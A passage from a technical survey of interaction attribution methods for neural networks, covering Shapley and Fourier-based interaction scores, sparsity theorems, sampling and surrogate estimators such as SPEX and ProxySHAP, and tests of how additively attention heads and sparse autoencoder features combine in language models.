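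The baseline matters in the same way. For three-way parity with all three inputs equal to 1, replacing missing inputs with 0 gives dividends of 1 for each input, −2 for each pair and 4 for the trio, so all seven groups have nonzero dividends. If a coin flip replaces each missing input instead, as in the XOR example from Aghilar and colleagues, only the starting value and the trio have nonzero dividends.

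In the paper with the "take it easy" example, Ren and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity depends on the baseline as well as on the trained network. To get fewer large dividends, they moved each baseline value by at most a tenth of a standard deviation from its average. Even these small changes reduced the number of large dividends in a network trained on television news data.

### A theorem about sparsity

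Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, tried to prove that short lists are to be expected. Let $\bar u_m$ be the average output when $m$ of the $n$ variables are present, measured from the output when none are. The theorem has three conditions:

- Limited order: no interaction involves more than $M$ variables, where $M$ is less than $n$.
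- Rising average: $\bar u_m$ never falls as $m$ increases.
- Gradual loss: masking some variables doesn't reduce the average output too sharply. For any $m' \le m$, $\bar u_{m'} \ge (m'/m)^p\,\bar u_m$ for some positive constant $p$. With $p = 1$, keeping half the variables preserves at least half the output on average.

The theorem then limits the number of order-$k$ interactions larger than a threshold $\tau$. The limit grows roughly as

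$$\frac{n^{p+\delta}}{\tau\,|\eta_k|}$$

Here $\eta_k$ is the sum of all order-$k$ interactions divided by the sum of their absolute sizes, and $\delta$ is a correction that can grow when interactions of different orders cancel. The proof needs $\eta_k$ because average outputs depend only on the sum of the interactions of each order. Suppose 18 of the 36 pairs in a nine-player game have a dividend of +1 and the other 18 have −1. Every average is then the same as if all 36 dividends were 0, and because $\eta_2 = 0$, the theorem sets no limit.

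The researchers checked the conditions on three language models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 sentences and ten words from each.

The limited-order condition was easy to satisfy, because setting $M$ to 9 excluded only the interaction among all ten words. High-order interactions were also usually close to zero. This result is stronger than it may seem, because a ten-word dividend adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so independent random errors in the outputs would make it 32 times as noisy as a single output.

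The average rose steadily for 84.5% to 89.9% of the sentences, depending on the model. The remaining sentences averaged 43 to 80 large interactions, compared with 29 to 51 for the others. This is still few, so sparsity does not require a steadily rising average. The constant $p$ was mostly between 0.9 and 1.5. Combining these measurements gave average limits of 184 to 293 large interactions, out of 1,024 possible.

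The three conditions alone do not guarantee a short list. A function of ten inputs that takes the OR of nine and ignores the tenth meets all three conditions with $M = 9$ and $p = 1$, but 511 of its dividends are 1 or −1. The theorem still holds because the totals for successive orders (9, −36, 84 and so on) largely cancel, which raises $\delta$ and loosens the limit.

Ren and colleagues list OR relationships among many inputs as an exception, along with parity, periodic functions and random noise. They suggest treating a large OR, such as "at least one of these patches is blue" for recognizing the sky, as one concept and removing it before counting the rest. But then someone has to know which functions the network computes, or at least which basis suits them, before the theorem is very informative about the network.

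Zhang and colleagues now use two conditions: the average output rises as more variables are present, and it changes smoothly. They report that both hold for most inputs in a range of models. For terms larger than $\varepsilon$, their limit is

$$\frac{B}{\eta\,\varepsilon}$$

where $B$ depends on the average outputs and $\eta$ again measures how much survives cancellation. In language models, $\eta$ was above 0.1 for more than 96.6% of inputs and averaged 0.376. In image classifiers, it was above 0.1 for more than 86.9% and averaged 0.247. A fall from 0.376 to 0.1 would nearly quadruple the limit.

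These values make severe cancellation look uncommon, which supports the claim of sparsity. But calculating $\eta$ requires knowing the interactions, so we can't use the limit to predict whether an untested network will use only a few. The researchers also estimated $B$ from 10,000 simulated sequences of averages and reported the value that 95% of them stayed within, which leaves out the worst cases.

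### Large interactions and their subsets

Most real inputs have far more than 10 or 20 parts. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) studied one model that classified movie reviews of 256 to 512 words and another that matched images with captions, using pairs with 60 to 85 patches and words. They could not test every subset, so they estimated Fourier coefficients from a sample of masked inputs until the fit had an $R^2$ above 0.9.

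They then listed the largest coefficients and checked whether removing one member from a group gave another group on the list. For a large coefficient on $abc$, for example, they looked for $ab$, $ac$ and $bc$. On average, more than 80% of these subsets were on the list. In a separate test, about 200 coefficients were as faithful as the full fitted description.

This pattern would be useful because a search could start with the parts that matter individually and build up to larger groups. However, the 80% figure includes single players, whose only immediate subset is the empty set, so a single player scores 100% whenever the constant term is on the list. Suppose a list of 100 coefficients contains the constant, 80 single players and 19 pairs, and no member of those pairs is on the list individually. The list would score 81% even though none of its pairs followed the pattern. A separate figure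 for groups of two or more would be better evidence of a hierarchy.

The evidence also comes from only 20 inputs and relies on fitted coefficients. The fits could leave up to a tenth of the variation unexplained, and that part may include interactions that break the pattern.

Like sparsity, hierarchy depends on the basis. Ten-input parity is hierarchical in AND terms, since every nonempty subset has a nonzero dividend. In the Fourier basis, the full set of ten inputs has a large coefficient but all ten of its nine-input subsets have a coefficient of 0, so a search that builds up from smaller Fourier terms would never reach the full set.

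### Are large dividends concepts?

Zhang's group has described large dividends as "symbolic concepts" that a network has learned. One objection is that every function has dividends, even one whose values are random. Another is that the number of large dividends depends on the baseline, the selected variables and the basis, as the examples above show.

Li and Zhang raised the first objection themselves, writing that the dividends might be "just a mathematical transformation". They replied that, if so, the same groups should not keep turning up in different inputs and networks.

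The same interactions recurred across inputs and networks. A list of 30 to 100 interactions usually covered more than 60% to 80% of the large ones in other inputs of the same category, and each interaction usually pushed the output in the same direction. When two networks learned the same task, 50% to 95% of one network's large interactions were also large in the other, and the overlap was highest for the strongest interactions. Random lists of the same length usually overlapped by less than 5%.

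When they also trained networks on data with some wrong labels, fewer interactions recurred across inputs, but the dividends reproduced the outputs as exactly as before. This is good evidence that recurrence reflects something the network learned, because the algebra is the same either way.

The comparison with random lists is too easy a test, though, because it ignores group size. Ten variables form 1,024 subsets, but only 55 of them are single variables or pairs. If two networks each had 30 large interactions drawn at random from those 55, they would share more than half of them on average, even if the networks had learned nothing else in common. A fairer comparison would draw random lists with the same mix of group sizes.

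Newer results suggest that group size affects how much networks share. Zhang and colleagues compared two pairs of language models and found that the effects of single variables and pairs were the most widely shared. They also trained two copies of an image classifier on separate halves of a dataset. More than 70% of the effect of single variables in one copy recurred in the other, compared with about 33% for groups of six. Across all sizes, 42.7% of the positive effect and 31.6% of the negative effect recurred.

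An earlier comparison of sizes also showed modest agreement. In the "take it easy" paper, Ren and colleagues trained pairs of networks that differed only in their starting parameters. They divided the overlap between the two sets of dividends by their combined extent, counting the overlap once, so identical sizes would score 1. Ordinary five-layer networks scored 0.25 to 0.40, which means the two sets share about 40% to 57% of their total size if their totals are equal. Training the networks to resist deliberately misleading inputs raised the scores to between 0.45 and 0.63.

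Even perfect transfer between networks would not show that AND and OR terms, rather than some other set of terms, are the network's concepts. Two networks with the same outputs on every masked input have the same coefficients in every basis, so their Fourier terms would transfer just as well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that interactions may be more fundamental than neurons, which don't transfer in the same way. But networks with different internal parts can have the same interactions, as in the two versions of the backup game. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that AND and OR terms are not the only representation and are not fully equivalent to the function the network computes.

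A large dividend that recurs is therefore good evidence that networks trained on a task respond to that combination of inputs. Calling it a concept also implies that the network has a part or process devoted to the combination. Masking inputs can't test that, because it doesn't measure anything inside the network.

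## Estimating interactions without testing every subset

Computing exact interaction scores for ten players takes 1,024 runs of the model, one for each subset of players. For GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, computing the 10,296 pair scores exactly would take $2^{144}$ runs. Researchers therefore estimate the scores by running the model on a sample of subsets. Their methods differ in how many scores each run helps to estimate and in the assumptions they make about the subsets they skip.

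### What complexity theory has proved

If we know a model only through its outputs, computing exact Shapley values requires testing every coalition. Each coalition's value has a nonzero weight in a player's Shapley value, so changing any one coalition's value changes the result. A method that skips even one coalition will be wrong for some games.

Even with access to the weights, probably no method can quickly compute exact Shapley values for every neural network. *Verified SHAP* (2026) notes that computing them is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Suppose a network with $n$ yes-or-no inputs outputs 1 if the inputs satisfy some formula and 0 otherwise, and a coin flip replaces each missing input. By efficiency, the Shapley values add up to the output minus the average output. The average output is the fraction of the $2^n$ possible inputs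 that satisfy the formula, so anyone who could compute the Shapley values quickly could also count the solutions quickly.

Exact Shapley values are easier to compute for some other models. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* that linear regression, decision trees and sums of trees that predict a number all allow exact computation in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. This holds if missing inputs take fixed baseline values or marginal averages. If they take conditional averages estimated from a dataset, the computation becomes NP-hard for the same models. It is also hard in general for tree ensembles that classify by vote and for neural networks, even with a single fixed baseline. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) shows that the computation is #P-hard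 for general tensor networks, which store a huge table as a product of small ones. It takes polynomial time for tensor trains, which link the small tables in a chain.

These theorems concern exact answers in the worst case. A particular trained network may be easier to score exactly, and an approximation may be good enough. We can also train one of the easy models, a sum of trees, to imitate a network and then compute exact scores for the trees.

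### Sampling coalitions

*Permutation sampling* estimates Shapley values from a random sample of player orders instead of all of them. Each order gives one measurement for every player, and the average of a player's measurements is unbiased, meaning its expected value is the player's true Shapley value.

The method is inefficient for pairs. Under the Shapley interaction index, an order provides a measurement of a pair only if the pair's two members are next to each other. An order of 144 heads has 143 neighboring pairs, so each pair is measured in one order out of 72 on average. Measuring a pair's joint effect also takes one extra run, with the later member on and the earlier one off, so each order takes about 286 runs. Measuring every pair once on average would take about 20,600 runs, and a pair usually needs more than one measurement.

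SHAP-IQ, the method of Fumagalli and colleagues, uses every run for every score. It rewrites the score of a group $S$ as a sum over all coalitions:

$$I_{\text{Sh}}(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S| - |S \cap T|}\; \frac{(n - |S| - r)!\; r!}{(n - |S| + 1)!}\; v(T), \qquad r = |T \setminus S|$$

For a pair, a run counts positively if both members are on or both are off, and negatively if only one is on. In the backup game, where $a$ and $b$ can replace each other and $c$ is always needed, every pair weight is ½. The run with only $b$ and $c$ on has value 1, so it adds +½ to $bc$ and −½ to both $ab$ and $ac$.

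To estimate the sum, SHAP-IQ draws coalitions at random and divides each contribution by the probability of drawing that coalition. The estimate is unbiased and converges to the true score as the sample grows, but it can be very noisy. If we draw each of the backup game's eight coalitions with equal probability, we must multiply each contribution by 8, so every draw gives 4, −4 or 0 as an estimate of a score that is ½ or −½. The noise depends on the size of the outputs, whereas in permutation sampling it depends on the differences between them.

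The noise also gets worse with more players and larger groups. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) proves that when coalition sizes are drawn evenly, the bound on the variance grows like $n/m$ for pairs and $n^2/m$ for trios, where $n$ is the number of players and $m$ is the number of runs. With 144 heads as players, the bound for trios is therefore on the order of 144 times the bound for pairs.

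SHAP-IQ reduces the noise by testing all the smallest and largest coalitions when there are few enough of them. In one comparison on 14-word movie reviews, Fumagalli and colleagues got better estimates by keeping only these coalitions and discarding the random sample. Those estimates were biased but had no sampling noise, so an unbiased method isn't necessarily more accurate.

Kolpaczki, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *SVARM-IQ*, sort the runs into groups, or strata, before averaging. For a pair $ij$, a coalition's stratum depends on whether it contains $i$, $j$, both or neither, and on the number $r$ of other players it contains. The pair's score is then

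$$I_{\text{Sh}}(ij) = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{r=0}^{n-2} \big(\bar v_{ij,r} - \bar v_{i,r} - \bar v_{j,r} + \bar v_{\varnothing,r}\big)$$

where each $\bar v$ is the average output in one stratum. Every run still helps to estimate every pair's score, because each coalition belongs to exactly one stratum for each pair. The advantage is that outputs within a stratum tend to vary less than outputs in general, and only the variation within strata adds noise.

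In one example, a vision model classified an image divided into 16 patches. Computing the exact scores took 65,536 runs of the model. With 5,000 runs, SVARM-IQ's scores for individual patches and pairs of patches were barely distinguishable from the exact ones, while permutation sampling made visible errors.

The estimates are unbiased if every stratum contains at least one run. The proof guarantees this with a warm-up that does one run in each stratum not already covered by exhaustive testing. Without the warm-up, a stratum may get no runs and keep its starting value of 0, which can bias the score. For GPT-2 small's 144 heads, the warm-up for pairs alone would take about 5.8 million runs. The number of strata grows exponentially with the order of the interaction, and trios would have about 554 million.

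KernelSHAP takes a different approach, based on the fact that Shapley values are the best weighted fit to the value table when each player has one score. It samples coalitions and solves the regression on the sample. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *KernelSHAP-IQ*, extend this to the Shapley interaction index one order at a time:

1. Fit the single scores.
2. Subtract their predictions from the sampled outputs.
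3. Fit the pair scores to what remains.
4. Repeat for larger groups if necessary.

In the third step, a pair's score affects the prediction only when exactly one of its members is on. The n-SII correction subtracts half of the pair's score from each member's score, so the prediction then includes −½ times the pair's score. When both members are on, the two deductions cancel the pair's own score.

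The paper proves that the pair estimates converge to the correct values and conjectures the same for larger groups. With a finite sample, KernelSHAP's scores for single inputs are biased, and their errors carry over into the pair scores. In tests on small regression models with 8 and 12 inputs, KernelSHAP-IQ was more accurate than all three sampling methods. On 14-word reviews, it matched SVARM-IQ for pairs and beat it for trios. A variant that fits interactions of all orders in a single regression does not converge to the correct interaction scores, but it was often more accurate with few runs.

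An ordinary regression needs at least as many different runs as unknowns, so it becomes impractical when there are too many unknowns. For GPT-2 small's heads, the unknowns include 10,296 pair scores and 487,344 trio scores.

### Searching for the large interactions

All four methods score each group up to the chosen order separately. If only a few interactions are large, as many of the experiments on trained networks suggest, searching for them can take less computation than listing every group.

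Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, search for large terms in the Fourier basis, whose signs depend on whether an even or odd number of a group's members are on. Trying every group would defeat the purpose, so they choose the masks in a pattern that allows them to work out which groups matter:

1. Wire every player to a random selection of eight master switches. The 256 settings of these switches determine 256 masks. A Fourier transform of the outputs gives 256 totals, each of which is the sum of many of the original coefficients. If few coefficients are large, many totals contain only one large coefficient.
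2. Repeat the runs with a chosen set of players flipped from on to off or off to on. A coefficient changes sign if an odd number of its group's members are in the flipped set. Different sets therefore produce a pattern of sign changes that identifies the group.
3. Build two more sets of masks with different wiring. Once one set reveals a coefficient, subtract it from the totals in the others, which may expose coefficients that it had hidden.

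For example, the second step might need to identify one player out of eight, numbered from 0 to 7 in binary. We flip all players whose first binary digit is 1, then those whose second digit is 1, then those whose third digit is 1. The three resulting signs give the player's number in binary. Larger groups need more flips, and small interactions elsewhere can corrupt some of the signs. SPEX chooses the flips with an error-correcting code, like those used to send messages over noisy channels, so it can identify a group even when some signs are wrong.

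Butler and colleagues estimate that finding interactions up to order five among 100 inputs takes about 20,000 runs, although there are about 79 million groups of up to five inputs. With the same settings, the number of runs grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs, so 1,000 inputs take about 1.5 times as many runs as 100.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on movie reviews and two question-answering tasks, with inputs of up to about 1,000 words or sentences. They used the coefficients as a *surrogate*, a simple function that predicts the model's output for any mask, and tested it on 10,000 new random masks per input. It predicted the outputs up to about 20% better than methods that score only individual words or sentences. For one question with 128 sentences of context, the strongest three-way interaction was among exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary.

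In another example, a trolley is rolling away from five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SPEX found that a four-way interaction among both uses of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever" favored the wrong answer. An index limited to pairs could not have captured this interaction. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the usual version of the trolley problem too well.

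SPEX depends on the coefficients being sparse and can fail if they aren't. Its 20,000 runs also take a lot of compute for a large model. ProxySPEX, introduced by Butler and colleagues, needs about a tenth as many. It also assumes that when a group has a large coefficient, its subsets usually do too. It draws random masks, runs the model and trains *gradient-boosted trees* on the results. These are small decision trees added one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. A tree that splits first on whether "never" is present, and then on whether "fails" is, contains terms for both words and for the pair. A tree of depth $d$ has at most $4^d$ Fourier terms, so ProxySPEX can extract them directly and keep the largest.

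Butler and colleagues compared the methods on four tasks with between 60 and 512 inputs. They used $\alpha n \log_2 n$ runs, with $\alpha$ equal to 2, 4, 6 or 8, or about 1,300 to 5,300 runs for 100 inputs. ProxySPEX predicted the model's output on new masks about 15% to 25% better than a sparse linear fit did. The linear fit stopped improving as the number of runs grew, but SPEX was competitive with it only at the larger budgets. The speedup was smaller than the reduction in runs, at about threefold for a small language model and fivefold for an image-caption model.

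### Noise, and conversion to Shapley scores

SPEX could have searched for large dividends instead, but Kang and colleagues say that an earlier algorithm that did so failed in practice because the dividends amplified noise. A fixed model's outputs may contain no random noise, but the many small interactions left out of a short list have a similar effect.

Suppose there are ten players and each output has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$. A pair's dividend adds and subtracts four outputs, so its error is $2\sigma$. A Fourier coefficient averages all 1,024 outputs, each with a plus or minus sign, so its error is $\sigma/32$. If a pair has a dividend of 1 and every other dividend is 0, the pair's Fourier coefficient is only ¼, but its error relative to its size is still 16 times smaller than the dividend's. This advantage shrinks for larger groups and disappears for the group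 of all ten, because its dividend also uses all 1,024 outputs.

We can calculate the other scores from the Fourier coefficients without running the model again. Let $F(T)$ be the coefficient of group $T$. By itself, this term contributes $F(T)$ to the output when every player is off. When every player is on, it contributes the same amount if $T$ has an even number of members and $-F(T)$ if the number is odd. The total to divide is therefore 0 for even groups and $-2F(T)$ for odd ones, and symmetry splits it equally:

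$$\phi_i = -2 \sum_{\substack{T \ni i \\ |T| \text{ odd}}} \frac{F(T)}{|T|}$$

The same reasoning applied to joint effects gives the pair scores and the dividends:

$$I_{\text{Sh}}(ij) = 4 \sum_{\substack{T \supseteq ij \\ |T| \text{ even}}} \frac{F(T)}{|T| - 1}, \qquad I_{\text{B}}(ij) = 4F(ij), \qquad m(S) = (-2)^{|S|} \sum_{T \supseteq S} F(T)$$

In the backup game, $F(c) = -3/8$ and $F(abc) = 1/8$, so the Shapley value of path $c$ is $-2(-\tfrac38 + \tfrac1{24}) = \tfrac23$. Since $F(ab) = -1/8$, the pair $ab$ has a score of $-\tfrac12$ under both the Shapley and the Banzhaf interaction index. Converting the coefficients back to dividends brings back some of the noise problem, because the formula multiplies any error in the coefficients of a five-player group by 32.

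### Fit a surrogate, then correct it

A surrogate's scores are exact for the surrogate, but the surrogate is not the model. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, add a correction for the difference. If $f$ is the surrogate, linearity gives

$$\phi_i(v) = \phi_i(f) + \phi_i(v - f)$$

The first term is easy to compute exactly if $f$ is linear or a sum of trees. The second is estimated with the same kind of sampling as SHAP-IQ, but on the surrogate's errors instead of the model's outputs. A better surrogate has smaller errors, which add less noise to the estimate.

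In the backup game, Faith-Shap's fit is off by 1/6 on six of the eight coalitions. Sampling the fit's errors evenly gives an estimate of ⅔, −⅔ or 0 per draw, compared with 4, −4 or 0 when we sample the outputs. The expected correction to each pair score is 0 because the fit's pair scores are already right.

The corrected estimate is unbiased only if the runs used for the correction are separate from those used to train the surrogate. Otherwise, the surrogate has been fitted to those runs, so its errors on them are misleadingly small. Witter and colleagues therefore divide the runs into ten parts, train on nine and use the tenth for the correction. They repeat this for each part and average the results. In 90 of 112 comparisons with tree surrogates, this was more accurate than using all the runs for both training and correction.

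They tested their method on eight datasets of mostly tabular features, with 40 runs per input feature. It estimates scores for single players only. The errors below are squared errors divided by the squared size of the true scores, averaged over the datasets:

| Method | Mean relative error |
|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00148 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00088 |
| Linear surrogate with correction | 0.00054 |
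| Leverage SHAP (KernelSHAP with better-chosen samples) | 0.00046 |
| Tree surrogate with correction | 0.00014 |

The trees did worse than KernelSHAP when there were few runs. The larger tests favored the trees, because for 30 or more inputs the explained model was a random forest, which a sum of trees should be unusually good at imitating. The researchers chose forests so that they could compute the true scores.

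Interaction terms can improve the estimates even when we want only one score per path. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds them to KernelSHAP's regression and then converts the fit into Shapley values. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) adds terms only for groups with an odd number of members, because the Fourier terms for even-sized groups don't affect the Shapley value. With roughly 1,000 such groups, its error was at least 6 times lower than Leverage SHAP's in every test and 62 times lower in one. *PolySHAP* reports that adding any number of interactions helps, but in the tests of the odd estimator, adding too many caused overfitting and reversed the gains.

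In May 2026, Thies and colleagues introduced ProxySHAP, which extends the corrected-surrogate approach to interactions of any order. The method uses a formula to turn each leaf of a decision tree directly into interaction scores. A leaf applies when certain players are on and certain others are off. For example, a leaf that applies only when $a$ and $b$ are both off has dividends of 1 for the empty coalition, −1 for each of the two players and 1 for the pair. The formula's running time grows with the number of leaves, while reading off Fourier terms can take time exponential in the depth of the tree.

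Tests of ProxySHAP covered 54 datasets of tables, text, images, graphs and image-caption pairs, usually with 30 explained examples from each. For games with up to 25 players, testing every coalition gave the true scores. Larger games mostly used models whose structure allows exact calculation. ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, often by several orders of magnitude. Many of the tabular models were themselves boosted trees, which favors a tree surrogate, but ProxySHAP kept its advantage on transformers and other kinds of model. A linear surrogate with interaction terms sometimes did better still, although it requires too much computation when there are many players.

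The correction was less reliable for interactions than for single scores. It helped with pairs in small and medium games, but for larger groups its noise could exceed the error it was meant to remove. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for games with fewer than 30 players, or when the number of runs is much larger than $n^{k-1}$ for interactions up to order $k$. In medium-sized games, this meant more than 10,000 runs. On image-caption pairs with about 60 to 72 players, the correction made the calculation about ten times slower without improving the result. Without the correction, any bias in the surrogate remains, even with unlimited runs.

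A surrogate can also copy the structure of the input. *TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) explains predictions about molecules with a tensor network that has one small table per atom and links the tables of bonded atoms. The size of the links limits how complicated the interactions between distant parts of the molecule can be. After training, the network gives Shapley values and interactions without further sampling.

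On graphs with up to 20 nodes, the estimated single scores had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the exact ones, where 1 means the same proportions. For pairs, the similarity was 0.96 to 0.97. The method reached a similarity of 0.95 with 10 to 100 times fewer runs than permutation sampling or SHAP-IQ. However, training the surrogate took time, and in one comparison a single explanation took 198 seconds, compared with 12 seconds for a method designed for graph neural networks. The surrogate was faster on average only if people asked many questions about the same molecule. It is also unclear what graph would suit a transformer's heads, since the residual stream lets each head affect every later layer.

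### Three sources of error

**Sampling noise** arises because the estimate uses a random sample of coalitions. It usually falls with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs. Repeating the estimate with new random coalitions shows how large the noise is.

**A wrong structural assumption** can cause errors that more runs don't fix. Suppose the output is the parity of ten players. Boosted trees choose splits one at a time, but knowing the state of any nine players gives no information about the parity, so no split improves the prediction until the tenth. SPEX would probably miss the interaction too with the settings used in its experiments, which are meant for groups of up to about five. This error is easy to notice because the surrogate would predict new coalitions badly, with an $R^2$ near 0.

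**Missing rare coalitions** is harder to notice, because the surrogate can predict well on average. Suppose 98 of a model's 100 heads each add 0.1 to the output. The other two, $a$ and $b$, back each other up, so removing either alone does nothing, but removing both lowers the output by 1. We remove each head independently with 5% probability to keep the model close to its normal state. Both $a$ and $b$ are then absent in one run out of 400 on average, or about 5 runs out of 2,000.

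The best additive surrogate for these runs has an $R^2$ of about 0.95, but it predicts a loss of only 0.1 from removing $a$ and $b$ together, when the true loss is 1. A surrogate with pair terms could represent the backup correctly, but it would have to learn it from five runs, and training designed to avoid overfitting might well fail to fit them. Testing on new masks drawn in the same way would barely reveal the mistake.

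If we removed each head with 50% probability, both backups would be absent in a quarter of the runs and the interaction would be easy to find. But the model might no longer work with half its heads missing. If the behavior also needed ten other heads, all ten would be on in only one in 1,024 runs. The choice of masks therefore determines which interactions rarely appear in the sampled runs.

Kang and colleagues measured their surrogates' $R^2$ on masks that leave each input on with a probability of 50%. With 100 inputs, 99.8% of such masks leave between 35 and 65 of them on. A surrogate with a high $R^2$ on these masks may therefore still be poor at predicting the effect of removing one or two inputs from an otherwise complete prompt. Both SPEX papers also report how much the model's output changed after removing the inputs that the surrogate ranked as most important. This helps check whether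 those inputs matter, but not whether the surrogate missed anything.

Heidari and Rabusseau prove that if a surrogate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true output on every coalition, its Shapley interaction scores for groups of $k$ are within $2^k\varepsilon$ of the true ones. This guarantee depends on the surrogate's largest error on any coalition, while $R^2$ measures average fit. They warn that interaction scores can be inaccurate even when $R^2$ is high. In one test, the estimated three-way scores had a cosine similarity of only 0.48 with the true ones. Adding coalitions that differed from the sampled ones only in a few linked nodes raised the similarity to 0.91.

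We can avoid this problem for pairs near the intact model by removing each pair of heads in turn. For GPT-2 small's 144 heads, this would take one run with nothing removed, 144 with one head removed and 10,296 with two, or 10,441 runs per prompt. This gives the exact joint effect of every pair, including any backup pairs, when all the other heads are on, without a surrogate or random sampling. It would still miss three heads that can each replace the other two, because removing any two of them has no effect. Testing every trio would take another 487,344 runs per prompt.

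## Sampled ablation of heads and features in larger models

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) estimated Shapley values for the 17,216 filters (groups of neurons that share weights) in an image classifier. Removing the 20 highest-scoring filters cut the classifier's accuracy from 74% to 8%. *Shapley Head Pruning* (Held and Yang, 2022) scored the 144 attention heads of a multilingual language model. Removing the four to nine heads with negative scores raised the model's accuracy on a reasoning task in all 15 languages tested.

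Both methods give each part a single number. More recent studies have sampled combinations of heads or features to test how well their separate effects predict their joint effect.

### Sixteen features at a time

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (October 2026) tested whether the effects of SAE features add up. For each prompt, the players were the 16 most active features at one layer and position. The researchers removed a feature by subtracting its contribution from the residual stream and running the later layers as usual. Everything else in the stream stayed in place, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct, so keeping all 16 features gives exactly the original model.

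The researchers drew 384 of the 65,536 subsets for each prompt, keeping each feature with 50% probability. They used 256 subsets to fit an additive model, with one score per feature, and tested it on the other 128. Their measure, the SAE Additivity Residual, is the share of the output's variance that the additive model leaves unexplained. With unlimited subsets, it would equal

$$\mathrm{SAR}_1 = \frac{\sum_{|T| \geq 2} F(T)^2}{\sum_{|T| \geq 1} F(T)^2}$$

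where $F(T)$ is the Fourier coefficient of group $T$. If the model may also use pair terms, the sum on top starts at groups of three.

The residual is 0 when there are no interactions and 1 for parity, but quite strong interactions can give low values. The AND and OR games each have a residual of 1/3. The four-path network has a residual of only 0.07, although 4 of its 12 units of output are a joint effect.

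Ma and colleagues studied six behaviors in Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B, including name copying, subject-verb agreement, factual recall and IOI. Across the 18 settings, the median residual ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so single effects explained about 92% to 98.5% of the variance for a typical prompt. The rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs averaged 0.978. Adding pair terms improved the correlation in every setting and raised the average to 0.996.

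The pair terms helped more in choosing the best combination. The test subset that the additive model ranked highest fell short of the true best by 2.7% of the output range on average, compared with 0.5% for the pairwise model. Extra terms of any kind can improve a model's fit, so the researchers also tried replacing the 120 pair terms with 120 random trio terms. The pair terms did better in every setting, which is good evidence that the pairwise effects are real.

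The size of the remainder after accounting for pairwise interactions is less certain, because the pairwise model's 137 coefficients must be estimated from 256 subsets. When fitted to 160 subsets, the pairwise model ranked combinations better than the additive model in only 9 of the 18 settings.

As with SPEX's random masks, a good average fit can hide poor predictions near the full model. On average, fewer than one of the 384 subsets removes at most two features. Suppose 16 features each supply 1/16 of the input to a component that squares its input, so the full output is 1. The additive model's residual is only 0.03, because most random subsets supply a total near 1/2, where the curve is fairly straight. But removing one feature from the full model lowers the output by 0.12, and the additive model predicts a loss of only 0.06.

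### What the residual depends on

The low residuals could come from the later layers, whatever we choose to remove, or from the way the SAE divides up the activation. To separate these, Ma and colleagues mixed the 16 contributions into 16 new ones. With three contributions, one such mixture is

$$\tfrac13(2d_1 + 2d_2 - d_3), \qquad \tfrac13(2d_2 + 2d_3 - d_1), \qquad \tfrac13(2d_3 + 2d_1 - d_2)$$

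These add up to $d_1 + d_2 + d_3$, so the states with everything on and everything off do not change. The later layers are also the same, and only the states in between differ. The mixture is a rotation of the coordinates.

The SAE features had a lower median residual than the rotated ones in all 18 settings, but the size of the gap varied. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the residuals were 0.022 for the SAE features and 0.120 for the rotated ones. For a greater-than comparison in the same model, they were 0.065 and 0.066.

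The choice of players therefore matters even when different sets of players make up the same activation. The gap could mean that the SAE has found the model's natural units, but there are other possible explanations. Each player is either on or off, so if one feature causes most of the variation, the game is nearly additive however nonlinear the model's response to that feature is. A rotation spreads the feature over several players, and the nonlinearity then appears as interactions among them. Some rotated subsets also contain a negative amount of a feature, which an SAE would not normally produce, so the model may respond to them in unusual ways.

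Other choices change the residual as well:

| What changes | Setting | Median residual |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Mistral-7B, layer 24 | 0.020 for name copying, 0.055 for factual recall |
| Layer | Mistral-7B, factual recall | 0.266 at layer 8, 0.055 at layer 24 |
| Players | Mistral-7B, subject-verb agreement | 0.022 for SAE features, 0.120 for rotated ones |
| Number of features | Gemma-3 1B, greater-than | 0.046 with 6 features, 0.087 with 20 |

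Residuals were lower at the last layer tested than at the first in eight of nine comparisons. The exception was name copying in Llama, where the residual rose from 0.200 at layer 8 to 0.256 at layer 27. A likely reason for the general decrease is that fewer nonlinear steps remain after a late layer. Residuals of rotated features also fell in eight of nine comparisons. All 18 main settings use layers 21 to 24, so their low residuals are a poor guide to residuals at earlier layers.

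Adding features to the game also increases the number removed at once, since half are off on average. With 20 players, about ten are removed instead of three. Subtracting only half of each removed feature's contribution reduced the residual in eight of nine settings. Single effects thus predict joint effects best when the intervention stays close to the original activation.

An SAE that is better by the usual measure, reconstruction, is not necessarily more additive. Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs at the same layer of Gemma-3 1B and found almost no correlation between how well an SAE reconstructed the activation and how often the additive model predicted a change in the wrong direction.

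### A harder test: steering

Steering means adding feature directions to the residual stream to change a model's behavior. Ma and colleagues took 16 published directions for Llama-3.1 8B, each in a different layer, and tested 1,024 combinations on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. The additive model left 64% of the variance in accuracy unexplained, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.587 with the true results. Adding pair terms reduced the unexplained variance to 39% and raised the rank correlation to 0.779.

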